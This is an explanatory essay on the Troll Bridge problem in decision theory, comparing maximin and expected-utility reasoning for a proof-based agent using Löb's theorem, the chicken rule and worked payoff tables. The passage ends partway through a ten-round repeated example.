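# Worst-case guarantees and expected utility in the Troll Bridge problem

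## The bridge, the troll and the two decision rules

Troll Bridge is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between actions when it doesn't fully know their results. An agent wants to cross a river. A troll under the bridge will blow up the bridge, with the agent on it, if and only if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. The agent can instead wade across the river, which is worse than crossing the bridge safely but much better than being blown up.

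Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) gave the story its usual utilities, which are scores for how good each outcome is for the agent. Staying off the bridge is worth 0, crossing safely +10, and crossing when the troll sets off its explosives −10.

Unlike an ordinary hazard such as a rotten plank, the danger in Troll Bridge depends on how the agent reasons. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, observe that traditional models of rational action treat the agent as separate from its environment, so it never has to reason about itself. Troll Bridge is a small and deliberately artificial case in which that assumption fails, because the agent would have to know whether its own reasoning is sound to know whether the bridge is safe.

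### The troll's rule

Demski replaced "a dumb reason", which is too vague for mathematics, with a precise condition about Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. PA has a handful of axioms for zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction. It can also express facts about computer programs and proofs, because both are strings of symbols, which numbers can encode. PA can therefore express statements about what PA itself proves. The usual shorthand for "PA proves the sentence X" is □X. The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, so □⊥ means that PA proves a contradiction and is therefore inconsistent.

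The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and □⊥ is true. The condition □⊥ is the trigger. A reader of Demski's post typed out the program in the comments, and with the notation tidied it looks like this, where A() is the agent's action and U() the utility it receives:

```
def U():
    if A() == "cross" and □⊥:
        return -10
    elif A() == "cross":
        return +10
    else:
        return 0
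```

Unlike the story, the code does not refer to the agent's reasons for crossing. An agent that crosses because of a coin toss arrives safely if PA is consistent, and even a careful agent that crosses is blown up with the bridge if PA is inconsistent.

The fit is closer for an agent whose only reasons are proofs in PA. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, true or false. If □⊥ holds, such an agent can find a proof that crossing is worth +10, but an equally valid proof that crossing is worth −10 also exists. Neither proof is evidence of what will happen, so the first is a dumb reason to cross.

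### An agent that acts on proofs

Demski's first agent is of exactly this kind. A proof-based agent takes the action for which it can prove the highest utility. (Older posts call the design modal UDT, after "updateless decision theory"; Demski prefers the plainer name.) For the bridge, its program runs down a list from the best outcome to the next best:

```
def A():
    if   □( A() = cross → U() = +10 ):  return "cross"
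    elif □( A() = stay  → U() = +10 ):  return "stay"
    elif □( A() = cross → U() = 0 ):    return "cross"
    elif □( A() = stay  → U() = 0 ):    return "stay"
    else:                               return "stay"
```

The agent looks for a proof that crossing yields +10 and crosses if there is one. Failing that, it looks for a proof that staying yields +10, then for proofs that either action yields 0, and if all these searches fail, it stays where it is. The program can mention A() inside its own definition because a program can contain a description of its own text. No computer could run the program as written, because no algorithm decides in general whether PA proves a given sentence. The theory still treats each condition as a definite mathematical fact, and a version that a machine could run would limit the length of the proofs it searches.

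Much of the trouble in this subject comes from how logic defines the arrow. "X → Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, so it is true whenever X is false. For example, "If the agent crosses, the moon is cheese" is true of any agent that does not cross.

### What PA can prove about itself

By Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency (¬□⊥) if it is consistent. Hardly any mathematician expects PA to be inconsistent, and stronger theories, such as the usual axioms of set theory, prove that it is consistent. But an agent that reasons only in PA cannot use those proofs. It can express the trigger in PA but will never prove that the trigger is false.

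Löb's theorem generalises this. If PA proves "if X is provable, then X", then PA proves X:

if PA proves □X → X, then PA proves X.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves □X → X only for sentences X that it already proves. This is surprising because □X → X seems to express only confidence that PA's proofs are correct, so one would expect PA to prove it for every X. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which X is ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is another way to write "PA is consistent", so if PA proved it, PA would also prove ⊥.

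One of the commenters on Demski's post described a friendlier bridge, which is safe if and only if PA proves that it is safe. This bridge is safe, although its definition also seems consistent with its being unsafe and not provably safe. Let S be the sentence "the bridge is safe". PA can prove □S → S from the bridge's specification, so by Löb's theorem it also proves S, and the bridge is therefore safe. As someone replied in the comments, the proof needs no reference to what the agent does. Demski uses the same theorem to derive that crossing the troll's bridge ends in an explosion.

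### The chicken rule

Decision theorists had already met this kind of difficulty in a much simpler problem, usually called five-and-ten. An agent may take either a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note. Let T be the sentence "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". Suppose the agent is programmed to take the five if PA proves T, and the ten otherwise. This program looks harmless because T is false on any sensible reading, so PA should not prove it.

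Suppose, though, that PA does prove T. The agent then takes the five and gets 5, so the first half of T is true. It does not take the ten, so the "if" part of the second half is false, which makes the second half true. Hence if T is provable, T is true. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □T → T, and by Löb's theorem it proves T. The agent finds the proof and takes the five instead of the ten.

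The proof is logically valid but useless as a guide to action, and writers on the subject call it spurious. In the general pattern Demski describes, an agent would reject an action if it could prove that it was not going to take it, and Löb's theorem turns that conditional into an actual rejection.

The remedy is the chicken rule. Before doing anything else, the agent checks whether PA proves that it will not take some action, and if so it takes that action at once. In five-and-ten this blocks the step from "PA proves T" to "the agent takes the five", because PA can no longer rule out that the rule makes the agent take the ten instead. If the theory is consistent, the rule never applies. If PA proved that the agent would not take the ten, the agent would take it, PA could verify this by running through the program, and PA would have proved a contradiction. An agent that acts on the chicken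 rule therefore has a sign that its logic is inconsistent.

The bridge-crossing program above has no separate line for the rule but behaves as though it did. If PA proved that the agent does not cross, it would also prove "if the agent crosses, it gets +10", again because the "if" part would be provably false, and the program's first line would then make the agent cross. Demski notes that all of his examples depend on some version of the rule.

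Agents that work with probabilities have their own reason to want it. A common way to evaluate an action is by its conditional expectation, the utility the agent expects on learning that it takes the action. To compute this for crossing, the agent takes the probability of each outcome together with crossing and divides by the probability of crossing:

E[U | cross] = Σ u · P(U = u and cross) / P(cross).

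If the agent is certain that it will not cross, P(cross) is 0 and the formula is undefined. The probabilistic chicken rule makes the agent cross whenever P(cross) = 0, so it can never be correctly certain that it will not cross.

### Where the problem came from

Troll Bridge grew out of a conjecture about logical counterfactuals, which Scott Garrabrant proposed in May 2015 at a decision theory workshop held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. Logical counterfactuals are claims about what would have happened if a program had returned a different output. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein call them counterpossibles, because a fixed program's output is a mathematical fact and it is logically impossible for it to be different. They argue that a decision theory for agents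 embedded in their environments needs some account of counterpossibles. When such an agent compares crossing the bridge with staying, at least one of the two options it supposes is logically impossible.

Garrabrant's idea was to use the length of proofs. If the shortest proof of "X → Y" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "X → not Y", then Y is a genuine consequence of supposing X. The workshop nicknamed it the Trolljecture. Sam Eisenstat found a counterexample, and he set out a simplified form of it in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. In his version action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, while action 2 pays 5 regardless. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 pays 10, and otherwise takes action 2. (Subtract 5 from each of these payoffs and double the result, and they become +10, −10 and 0, so the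 stakes are those of the bridge on a different scale.)

Eisenstat showed that PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0" and does not prove the opposite. By Garrabrant's criterion, an agent that took action 1 would therefore have got 0, and PA would have been inconsistent. Eisenstat thought both conclusions were intuitively wrong, because one would expect action 1 to yield 10 and leave arithmetic unchanged. To answer the possible objection that the criterion compares two proofs and here there is only one, he capped the length of the proofs that the agent searches. PA then proves both conditionals, but the proof that action 1 yields 0 is short, while any proof that it yields 10 is longer than the cap.

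*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* reports a revised version of the conjecture from a later workshop. According to an update at the top of the post, Eisenstat had a counterexample to that version too.

Demski's August 2019 post presented the result in a memorable form. He credited all of the results to Eisenstat and tentatively credited the troll story to someone he names only as Tsvi. He complained that the original contained only mathematics and that nobody searching for "troll bridge" would find it.

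### Maximin and expected utility

Eisenstat allowed that one might not feel strongly that action 1 would yield 10, and that a probability distribution with some weight on 10 and some on 0 might best describe one's beliefs. But he was surprised that any notion of counterfactual would make 0 certain. If both outcomes are possible, the agent needs a rule for choosing between an action with an uncertain result and one with a sure result, and decision theory has two well-known candidates.

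An ordinary choice shows how they work. An ice-cream seller has to pick a pitch for the day, either on the seafront or in a covered market, before she knows the weather. Her takings would be:

| | Dry day | Wet day |
|---|---|---|
| Seafront | 100 | 10 |
| Covered market | 40 | 40 |

The worst-case bound of an option is the utility it is guaranteed to yield in every situation the agent has not ruled out. The bound is 10 for the seafront and 40 for the market. The maximin rule picks the option with the highest bound, which here is the market.

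Expected utility is the average of an option's possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If p is the probability of a dry day, the seafront has an expected utility of 100p + 10(1 − p), or 10 + 90p, and the market has 40. An expected-utility maximiser goes to the seafront when p is above 1/3. With an 80 per cent chance of dry weather, the seafront's expected utility is 82, against 40 for the market. With a 20 per cent chance, it is 28, and both rules select the market.

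Maximin requires no probabilities, only a list of the situations that are still possible, and the choice depends on that list. If the seafront's takings on a dry day rose from 100 to 10,000, the maximin choice would still be the market. It would also be the market if the takings stayed at 100 and the chance of rain fell to one in a thousand, although the seafront would then have an expected utility of 99.91. But if the seller can rule out rain altogether, the seafront's worst-case bound rises to 100 and it becomes the maximin choice. For an expected-utility maximiser, the step from one in a thousand to zero makes almost no difference, because it raises the seafront's expected utility only from 99.91 to 100.

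The proof-based agent has more in common with maximin than with expected utility maximisation. It doesn't calculate averages, and it acts on a utility it has proved, which amounts to a guarantee. Demski's post also describes an agent that maximises expected utility. That agent refuses to cross too, though caution plays little part in its refusal.

The troll's bridge fits into a table of the same shape, with "PA is consistent" in place of the dry day and "PA is inconsistent" in place of the wet one. Crossing yields +10 in the first case and −10 in the second, and staying yields 0 in both. The table doesn't show one difference between the two problems. Where the seller sets up her stall neither affects the rain nor gives her evidence about it, so the same p applies to both rows. The agent's choice doesn't affect whether PA is consistent either, but the agent reasons in PA, and the fact that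 it crosses might be evidence about the state of its reasoning.

The agent has both the troll's program and its own, and it knows the troll's rule exactly. It must decide whether to cross without knowing whether the rule's trigger holds, and if PA is consistent, no proof in PA can settle that.

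## The case for never crossing: the best guaranteed outcome

An agent that cannot find out whether the trigger holds can still compare the worst possible outcomes of its two actions. A commenter named Gurkenglas wrote in the thread below *Troll Bridge* that "the best worst-case utility bound requires never to cross the bridge". Gurkenglas made the remark in passing and gave no calculation, but one is easy to supply, and even Demski accepts the conclusion for one kind of agent.

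### How the remark came up

Gurkenglas had opened the exchange by defending the proof-based agent. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which means it has proved that its own logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the bridge blows up, and the agent should not cross. Gurkenglas thought the reasoning seemed sane when put this way.

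Demski replied in the comments on *Troll Bridge* that the reasoning was neither obviously pathological nor obviously sane, and he compared it with a mistake in chess. A player can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. But she believes that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the rest of the combination. She therefore expects to miss the checkmate if she makes the move, so she doesn't make it. Demski thought she should work out what follows from the move before concluding anything about her own competence. Otherwise she may reason in a circle, avoiding a move only because it looks mad when her avoiding it is the only reason it looks mad.

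Gurkenglas took Demski to be implying that the agent's reasoning stops being sane when the game is repeated, and replied with two repeated versions of the bridge. In the first, the first crossing shows whether the agent's logic is sound. In the second, the troll demands sound reasoning at every crossing, whatever the agent has observed before. The worst-case bound favours not crossing in both versions, however many safe crossings might follow. In the first version, the agent learns something by crossing, but in the worst case it learns because the bridge explodes. In the second, past safe crossings don't guarantee that the next will be safe, so every crossing has the same worst case as the first.

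Gurkenglas also offered a chess example in favour of caution. A player's skill varies from day to day, and three parts of her mind vote on her moves, with weights she doesn't know. One part plays sound chess, one likes to move big pieces, and one tries to win given how the others are likely to vote. A gambit would win 80 per cent of the time if the sound part were in sole charge, and a quieter move would win 75 per cent. But the part that likes big pieces would ruin the gambit. If ruin means certain defeat, the quieter move is better when the chance of ruin exceeds one in sixteen, because 0.8 × 15/16 = 0.75.

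Demski conceded that a player may reasonably expect further bad moves after a bad-looking one, provided that she has some independent reason to think the first move bad. The example is a good defence of self-doubt, but it does not support maximin. Its reasoning weighs 80 per cent against 75 and allows for a probability of ruin, which is an expected-utility calculation. Maximin ranks the two moves equally, since the worst case of each is a lost game. The bridge is different because one of the agent's options, not crossing, has no bad outcome.

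### The calculation for a single crossing

The agent has not ruled out that PA is inconsistent, so the worst-case bound for crossing is −10. The bound for staying is 0, so staying is the maximin choice.

The agent might hope to do better by leaving the choice to chance. Suppose it crosses with probability q and otherwise stays. Its average utility is then

10q if PA is consistent, and −10q if PA is inconsistent.

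The bound is the lower of the two, −10q, and it is highest when q is 0. A 1% chance of crossing lowers the bound from 0 to −0.1. The bound applies only to the average over the random device's outcomes, because the agent could get −10 once the device has selected crossing.

In some other problems, choosing at random does raise the guarantee. Suppose someone hides a coin in one hand, and a player wins 1 for guessing correctly and loses 1 for guessing wrong. If she settles on either hand, her guarantee is only −1, because the coin may be in the other. If she picks each hand with probability 1/2, her expected payoff is 0 wherever the coin is. Randomizing helps here because the two guesses fail in different situations. At the bridge, crossing fails when PA is inconsistent and staying never fails, so mixing them only adds some of crossing's risk to staying.

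The argument requires very little information. Like any maximin argument, it uses no probabilities. It also doesn't depend on whether the agent's crossing would be evidence that PA is inconsistent, or on whether being blown up is ten times or ten thousand times as bad as wet feet.

The case for never crossing depends on two assumptions. The first is that the agent has not ruled out □⊥. If it accepted the set-theoretic proof that PA is consistent, the bound for crossing this bridge would be +10 and maximin would select crossing. The second is that staying is safe. A commenter on *Troll Bridge* noted that an agent could cross if it expected less than −10 from staying, but called that expectation silly. That is right for the bridge as Demski describes it, but few real alternatives guarantee 0. If the stream might drown the agent, and drowning is as bad as being blown up, both bounds are −10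 and maximin ranks the two options equally.

### Why a proof amounts to a worst case

The proof-based agent only searches for proofs, but Gödel's completeness theorem of 1929 explains why this search gives the same result as calculating a minimum over situations.

The theorem is about models of PA, which are structures in which all of PA's axioms are true. The ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on form one model. Other models contain all the ordinary numbers and also further elements, called nonstandard numbers, that are larger than every ordinary number. By the completeness theorem, PA proves a sentence exactly when the sentence is true in every model of PA.

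PA proves the sentence "if the agent crosses, its utility is at least b" exactly when crossing yields at least b in every model in which the agent crosses. So the highest bound that PA can prove for crossing is the lowest utility that crossing yields across those models. The models correspond to the dry and wet days in the ice-cream seller's problem. An agent that takes the action with the highest provable bound follows maximin, with the models of its logic as the situations it has not ruled out.

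(Demski's agent looks for proofs of exact utilities rather than bounds, which is a little stricter. If an action yields 10 in some models and 20 in others, PA proves a bound of 10 but no exact figure. At the bridge the difference has no effect.)

For crossing, the highest provable bound is −10. Assume that PA is consistent. The argument then runs as follows.

1. By the second incompleteness theorem, PA does not prove ¬□⊥. By the completeness theorem, ¬□⊥ must therefore be false in some model. Call this model M. In M, the sentence "PA proves a contradiction" is true.
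2. PA can verify that an inconsistent theory proves everything. So in M the sentence "PA proves X" is true for every X.
3. In particular, "PA proves that crossing yields +10" is true in M. This is the first condition in the agent's program, so in M the agent crosses.
4. The trigger holds in M as well, so the agent gets −10.

M is a counterexample to every bound above −10. It also shows that PA proves neither "if the agent crosses, it gets +10" nor "if the agent crosses, it gets 0", because both sentences are false in M. The agent would cross only if it found a proof of one of these sentences, so it stays.

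This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA can prove that if PA is consistent, the agent does not cross. The contrapositive is that if the agent crosses, PA is inconsistent. Given the troll's rule, it follows that if the agent crosses, it gets −10. Gurkenglas's informal defence of the agent is in effect a summary of that proof. Demski's derivation uses Löb's theorem and looks circular because it begins by supposing that the agent has already proved that crossing is bad. The argument through M reaches the same conclusion without that supposition.

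In every model in which this agent crosses, PA is inconsistent and the bridge explodes, so −10 is the best outcome of crossing as well as the worst. Another commenter on *Troll Bridge* noted that supposing the agent crosses leaves only the models in which PA proves a contradiction, but still blamed the refusal on the agent's excessive caution. Demski disagreed, saying that worst-case reasoning was not really the cause. For the proof-based agent, each is partly right. The agent refuses because it lacks a guarantee, as a maximin agent would, but evaluating the same models less cautiously would still give crossing no more than −10.

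Gurkenglas's sentence makes both claims, since it goes on to say that the agent "knows crossing blows A up". The claim about the bound holds for anyone who cannot rule out □⊥, even someone who thinks crossing would probably be safe, while the claim about knowledge holds for an agent whose crossing depends on proofs in PA. The ordinary two-by-two table has a cell in which the agent crosses and gets +10. A maximin reasoner accepts that this outcome is possible but gives it no weight, whereas for the proof-based agent no model corresponds to that cell.

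In *Troll Bridge*, Demski writes that it "makes sense" for a proof-based agent not to cross a bridge whose safety depends on the consistency of its logic. He objects to the agent's certainty that crossing would lead to an explosion, and thinks it should be unsure. Later in the thread he wavered on this objection, saying he might come to see the agent's reasoning as sane, because such an agent would never take the risk unless something had gone wrong. He maintained his full objection for agents that use probabilities.

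The agent cannot dismiss M as a possibility unless it knows that PA is consistent. The "proof" of a contradiction in M is encoded by a nonstandard number, so nobody could write it down. It would have more steps than any ordinary number can count. If PA is consistent, a troll that checks real proofs will never find a contradiction, and the explosion cannot happen.

The proof-based agent can still act in some problems. In five-and-ten, it can prove that taking the ten yields 10, so it takes the ten. This result holds in M as well as in the ordinary numbers, because the value of a banknote doesn't depend on what PA proves. Models like M lower a bound only where the payoffs depend on provability, as the troll's do. The proof-based agent is therefore better off than an agent that acts only when sure of its own consistency. A commenter who defended the proof-based agent remarked that an agent with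 that requirement would never act, and that this would not be its fault, because the certainty it requires does not exist.

### Opponents and missing probabilities

A proof-based agent has no real alternative to maximin at the bridge, but an agent that could follow another rule needs a reason to choose this one. The decision theory literature has two general justifications for maximin, one from game theory and one from statistics.

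John von Neumann supplied the first in 1928, for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. He proved that every such game with two players and finitely many options has a value v. One player can choose so that she averages at least v whatever her opponent does, and the opponent can choose so that she averages at most v. In the hidden-coin game, v is 0. A player who insists on her guarantee gives up nothing against an opponent who plays well, since she could not have averaged more, but she can win less than she could have against a careless one. If the coin is always in the left hand, a player who keeps guessing at random averages 0, though she could have won 1 every time.

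The bridge can be written as a game of this kind. The agent picks a row of the table, "cross" or "stay", and an opponent picks a column, "PA is consistent" or "PA is inconsistent". A hostile opponent would pick inconsistency, the agent would stay, and neither could gain by changing, so the value of the game is 0. In the actual problem, though, nobody picks the column. The troll has no say in whether PA is consistent, and it follows a fixed rule and has no stated preferences. A troll that wanted to minimise the agent's utility would blow up the bridge at every crossing, but this one does so only if □⊥ is true. Von Neumann's reason for maximin, that an opponent is trying to minimise the agent's payoff, therefore doesn't apply.

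Whoever designs the troll is a better candidate for the opponent. In the comments on *Troll Bridge*, Demski explains that the trigger is meant to be tailored to the decision theory under examination, so that the theory's own supporters would agree that the agent crossed for a bad reason. If someone changes the agent, Demski changes the troll to match. This resembles a contest, and an agent that expected to meet such designers would have some reason to consider its worst case. Demski doubts that this will often matter. The practical case he could think of involved alien superintelligences that set traps for human-made AI, and he said it was not high on his list of concerns. □⊥ would also be a poor trigger for a designer who simply wanted the agent to lose, because it almost certainly does not hold.

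The second justification suits the bridge better. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald studied how to choose a statistical procedure when the true state of the world is unknown and no probabilities are available for the possible states. He proposed choosing the procedure whose largest expected loss is smallest, which is maximin stated in terms of losses. Wald borrowed the mathematics of games and treated nature as the opponent, but his argument doesn't require nature to be hostile. It rests on the lack of probabilities for the states, which leaves expected utility over them undefined.

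Demski's specification gives no probability for □⊥, and it is hard to see how observation could supply one. An ice cream seller can estimate the chance of rain by counting wet days, but there is only one PA, its consistency is a fixed mathematical fact, and there is no series of similar theories from which to take a frequency. The proof-based agent is an extreme case because it has no degrees of belief, only sentences it has proved and sentences it has not.

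Treating the unknown possibilities as equally likely, the obvious substitute, gives different probabilities depending on how the possibilities are divided up. Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, illustrates this with his six-year-old godson, who knows only that three people called Joe, Donald and Jo are standing for president. The boy could give each of them a third. He could also start with "Joe wins" and "Joe loses", give each a half, and then divide the second half between Donald and Jo. He has no evidence that favours either division.

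The same happens at the bridge. Equal shares for "consistent" and "inconsistent" give consistency a probability of one half. But one could also list three cases: PA proves a contradiction in fewer than a million lines, it proves one but only in longer proofs, or it proves none. Equal shares then give consistency one third, and a finer list would give it less. Maximin avoids this problem because the lowest utility is −10 for crossing and 0 for staying, however finely the agent divides the ways in which PA might be inconsistent.

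Pettigrew draws a more limited conclusion than a supporter of maximin would like. He is writing about how a person should choose degrees of belief, not actions. He argues that the rule for choosing her first degrees of belief cannot use probabilities, because she has none yet. But he does not require everyone to adopt the most cautious rule. He defends a family of rules that covers a wide range of attitudes to risk, and he holds that rationality permits many of them. Once she has initial degrees of belief, he has her respond to new evidence with a risk-neutral rule that uses them.

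If his view carries over to actions, an agent with no degrees of belief may follow maximin at the bridge but need not, while an agent that already has some degree of belief in PA's consistency no longer has an excuse for ignoring it. The proof-based agent has no degrees of belief, but a mathematician facing the same bridge does. She knows that people have worked with PA for well over a century without meeting a contradiction, and that stronger theories prove its consistency. This knowledge doesn't change the worst-case bound, but Wald's argument gives her no reason to ignore it.

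### When the explosion costs a millionth

The strongest objection to maximin is that it rejects crossing even when the possible loss is tiny. *Troll Bridge* considers an explosion with a payoff of only −0.000001. Demski uses this example against an agent that works with probabilities and has become certain that the bridge will blow up, and he treats its refusal to cross as a sign of faulty reasoning. The example also counts against maximin, although a maximin agent need not be certain of anything. The worst-case payoff is now −0.000001 for crossing and still 0 for staying, so the agent stays, giving up a possible gain of 10 to avoid a possible loss one ten-millionth the size.

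This follows because the rule uses only the order of the outcomes, which looked like a strength earlier. If the order stays the same, the rule gives the same choice whether the worst outcome is death or a scratch.

The best reply to the objection that the agent gives up a higher average payoff is that maximin aims only to guarantee a minimum. An agent that follows it at the bridge will never end up below 0, whether or not PA is consistent, and no other choice achieves this. Such a guarantee can be useful. An engineer who must certify that a structure will carry a given load, for example, needs to know its minimum strength, because a good average would not make up for a single collapse.

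The reply describes maximin correctly but gives only a weak reason to adopt it at these stakes. An engineer cares about the minimum because a failure below it is a disaster, and a utility scale that represented her interests would drop sharply at that point. Here the drop is a millionth. Utilities are supposed to include everything that matters to the agent, so if falling below 0 were terrible, the figure of −0.000001 would be wrong. If the figure is right, a guarantee of at least 0 is worth hardly more to the agent than a guarantee of at least −0.000001, and accepting the lower guarantee would let it cross.

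A supporter of maximin can reply, following Wald, that without probabilities there is no average for the agent to forgo. This answers the complaint if it is about averages, but it does not show that the agent should consider only the worst outcome. Pettigrew's family of rules also uses no probabilities, yet it allows for people who are more willing to take risks. The supporter's case is stronger with the original −10, where the possible loss is as large as the possible gain and an agent without probabilities has no reason to prefer crossing.

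## The case for crossing: the troll as a risk to be weighed

An agent that has degrees of belief can treat the troll as an ordinary danger whose probability it can estimate. In a comment on *Troll Bridge*, andrew jacob sauer argued that an agent "confident but not certain of its consistency" would cross because crossing would have an expected utility above zero. The commenter added that crossing for this reason doesn't show that the agent is inconsistent.

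Demski agreed that the agent seems like it should behave this way. His post describes the same reasoning, in which the agent can't know whether the bridge will blow up, because that depends on facts about itself, but "the odds look decent". However, the case for crossing assumes that the agent can keep those odds fixed while it considers crossing, and Demski denies that an agent which reasons about itself can do this.

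### What a crossing is worth

Let p now stand for the probability that the trigger holds, and suppose that p is the same whether the agent crosses or stays. Crossing yields −10 with probability p and +10 with probability 1 − p, so its expected utility is

10(1 − p) − 10p = 10 − 20p.

Staying is worth 0, so crossing is better when p is below 1/2. An agent 90 per cent confident in PA's consistency values crossing at 8, and one 99 per cent confident values it at 9.8.

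If the explosion costs L instead of 10, the expected utility of crossing is 10 − (10 + L)p. This is above 0 when

p < 10/(10 + L).

The limit moves a long way as the loss changes:

| Loss L from the explosion | Crossing pays if p is below |
|---|---|
| 0.000001 | about 0.9999999 |
| 10 | 1/2 |
| 990 | 1/100 |
| 9,999,990 | 1/1,000,000 |

The first row is Demski's example of a nearly harmless explosion. He writes that the agent should then cross unless the probability it gives to its own consistency is "similarly small". Under the formula, the threshold is a probability of about one in ten million that PA is consistent.

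Expected utility can favour crossing or staying, depending on how bad the explosion would be. An agent with p = 1/1,000 crosses when the explosion would mean a loss of 990 and stays when it would mean a loss of 9,999,990. Maximin recommends staying in both cases.

Expected utility can also separate options that maximin ranks equally, such as crossing the bridge and wading through a stream in which the agent might drown. If drowning is worth −10 and has probability r, wading has an expected utility of −10r, and crossing is better when p is below (1 + r)/2. If r is 0.2, for example, the agent should cross when p is below 0.6.

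### When the two rules agree

If each action has a single known outcome, its worst case and its average are the same number, so maximin and expected utility recommend the same action. Both recommend taking the ten in five-and-ten once the agent knows what each note is worth. At the troll's bridge, both would recommend crossing if the agent knew that PA was consistent and staying if it knew that PA was inconsistent. They disagree there only because the agent is uncertain whether PA is consistent.

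Even then, the two rules lead to different choices only when p is below the limit, 10/(10 + L). At exactly that value, an expected-utility maximiser is indifferent between crossing and staying. At L = 10, a maximiser with p = 0.7 values crossing at −4 and stays, just as a maximin agent does. So a single refusal isn't enough to tell which rule an agent follows.

Wald's statistical theory has a name for such discouraging beliefs. Imagine that an adversary could choose p for the agent, and that the agent would then maximise expected utility. The most it could expect is the larger of its two options:

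V(p) = max(10 − 20p, 0).

V falls from 10 when p is 0 to 0 when p is 1/2, and stays at 0 for larger p. The adversary would do the most damage by choosing any p from 1/2 to 1. Wald called such a distribution a least favourable prior, where a prior is the set of probabilities someone holds before seeing the evidence.

The lowest value of V is 0, which is also the best guarantee available at the bridge. The two are equal by von Neumann's theorem about zero-sum games, which implies that the best guarantee equals the best expected utility under a least favourable prior whenever there are finitely many actions and situations and random choices are allowed. A maximin choice therefore also maximises expected utility for someone who holds that prior.

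This lets us judge how cautious maximin is in a particular case. If the loss from the explosion is 9,999,990, refusing to cross makes sense for anyone who thinks there is at least a one-in-a-million chance that PA is inconsistent, as many careful people might. If the loss is 0.000001, refusing makes sense only for someone almost certain that PA is inconsistent.

### Choosing without a value for p

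Someone who finds maximin too cautious can use another criterion without a value for p. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists four criteria for decision under ignorance, where the agent has no probabilities for the possible outcomes. Maximin is one, and an agent using any of the other three would be more willing to cross.

Laplace's principle of insufficient reason gives each possibility the same probability. If the two possibilities are "consistent" and "inconsistent", p is 1/2 and crossing is worth 5 − L/2, so the agent crosses if L is below 10 and is indifferent at 10. But the probabilities again depend on how the agent lists the possibilities. If it counts short and long contradictions separately, p rises to 2/3, and crossing in the original problem, where L is 10, is worth about −3.3.

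Leonard Savage's minimax regret avoids this difficulty. An action's regret in a given situation is the difference between its utility and that of the best available action. Staying has a regret of 10 if PA is consistent, and crossing has a regret of L if PA is inconsistent.

| | Regret if PA is consistent | Regret if PA is inconsistent | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 0 | L | L |
| Stay | 10 | 0 | 10 |

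The rule selects the action whose largest regret is smallest, so the agent crosses if L is below 10, stays if L is above 10, and is indifferent if L is 10. The result is the same however finely the agent divides up the ways in which PA might be inconsistent.

Minimax regret also differs from maximin on whether to randomise. When the agent crosses with probability q, its average regret is 10(1 − q) if PA is consistent and Lq if it is not. The larger of these is smallest when q = 10/(10 + L), which is 1/2 for the original bridge. A maximin agent sets q to 0 because it considers only the possible loss, while a regret-minimising agent also counts the missed gain.

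The rule has its own defect, which is that adding an option the agent would never take can reverse its choice between the other two. When L is 8, the agent crosses. If the agent is also offered a bet that gains 5 if PA is inconsistent and loses 20 if it is consistent, it rejects the bet, which has a largest regret of 30. But the bet raises the best available utility in the inconsistent case from 0 to 5, so the largest regret of crossing rises from 8 to 13. Staying still has a largest regret of 10, so the agent now stays.

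Leonid Hurwicz's rule scores an option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes. If λ is the weight on the best outcome, crossing scores 10λ − L(1 − λ) and staying scores 0. The agent therefore crosses if λ is above L/(10 + L), which is 1/2 when L = 10. Maximin is the special case in which λ is 0. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, attaches the weight to the worst outcome instead, so a high weight there means caution.

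λ takes the place of 1 − p in the expected-utility formula, but it is not a probability. Pettigrew reads it as a measure of the agent's attitude to risk. The difference affects choices when there is a second bridge with the same payoffs, whose troll blows it up if PA is *consistent*. An agent with λ = 0.6 crosses both bridges, because each offers +10 at best and −10 at worst. An expected-utility maximiser that prefers to cross the first bridge must prefer not to cross the second, since PA cannot be both probably consistent and probably inconsistent.

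Pettigrew rejects maximin for an "excess of caution", and his example doesn't depend on probabilities either. The chooser knows nothing about which of two situations is actual. One option yields 1 in the first situation and slightly more than 1 in the second. The other yields slightly less than 1 in the first and 1,000 in the second. Maximin requires the first option. Pettigrew thinks the second is at least permissible, and a Hurwicz agent chooses it unless λ is extremely small. The bridge with a loss of 0.000001 has the same structure, so the lack of a value for p doesn't by itself justify staying.

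Pettigrew raises another problem, which appears at the bridge when L is 0. Crossing yields 10 or 0 and staying yields 0 in both cases, so crossing is never worse and may be better. Yet the worst case is 0 for both, so maximin permits either. He notes that a separate ban on options that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse would fix this. With the ban, the agent must cross when L is 0 but must stay when L is even a millionth.

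### Ten rounds at the bridge

When the problem is repeated, an agent gives up much more expected utility for maximin's guarantee. Gurkenglas described two repeated versions of the bridge but gave no numbers. The figures that follow are illustrative and come from neither the comments nor Demski's post. They assume ten rounds, p = 0.1, and that the agent loses 10 utility in an explosion but can keep playing.

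In the first version, the trigger stays the same throughout and the first crossing reveals whether it holds. The agent can adopt the policy "cross, and continue if safe". With probability 0.9 it crosses safely ten times and collects 100. With probability 0.1 it loses 10 in the first round and then stays off the bridge. The policy is worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 10 = 89,

and its worst case is −10.

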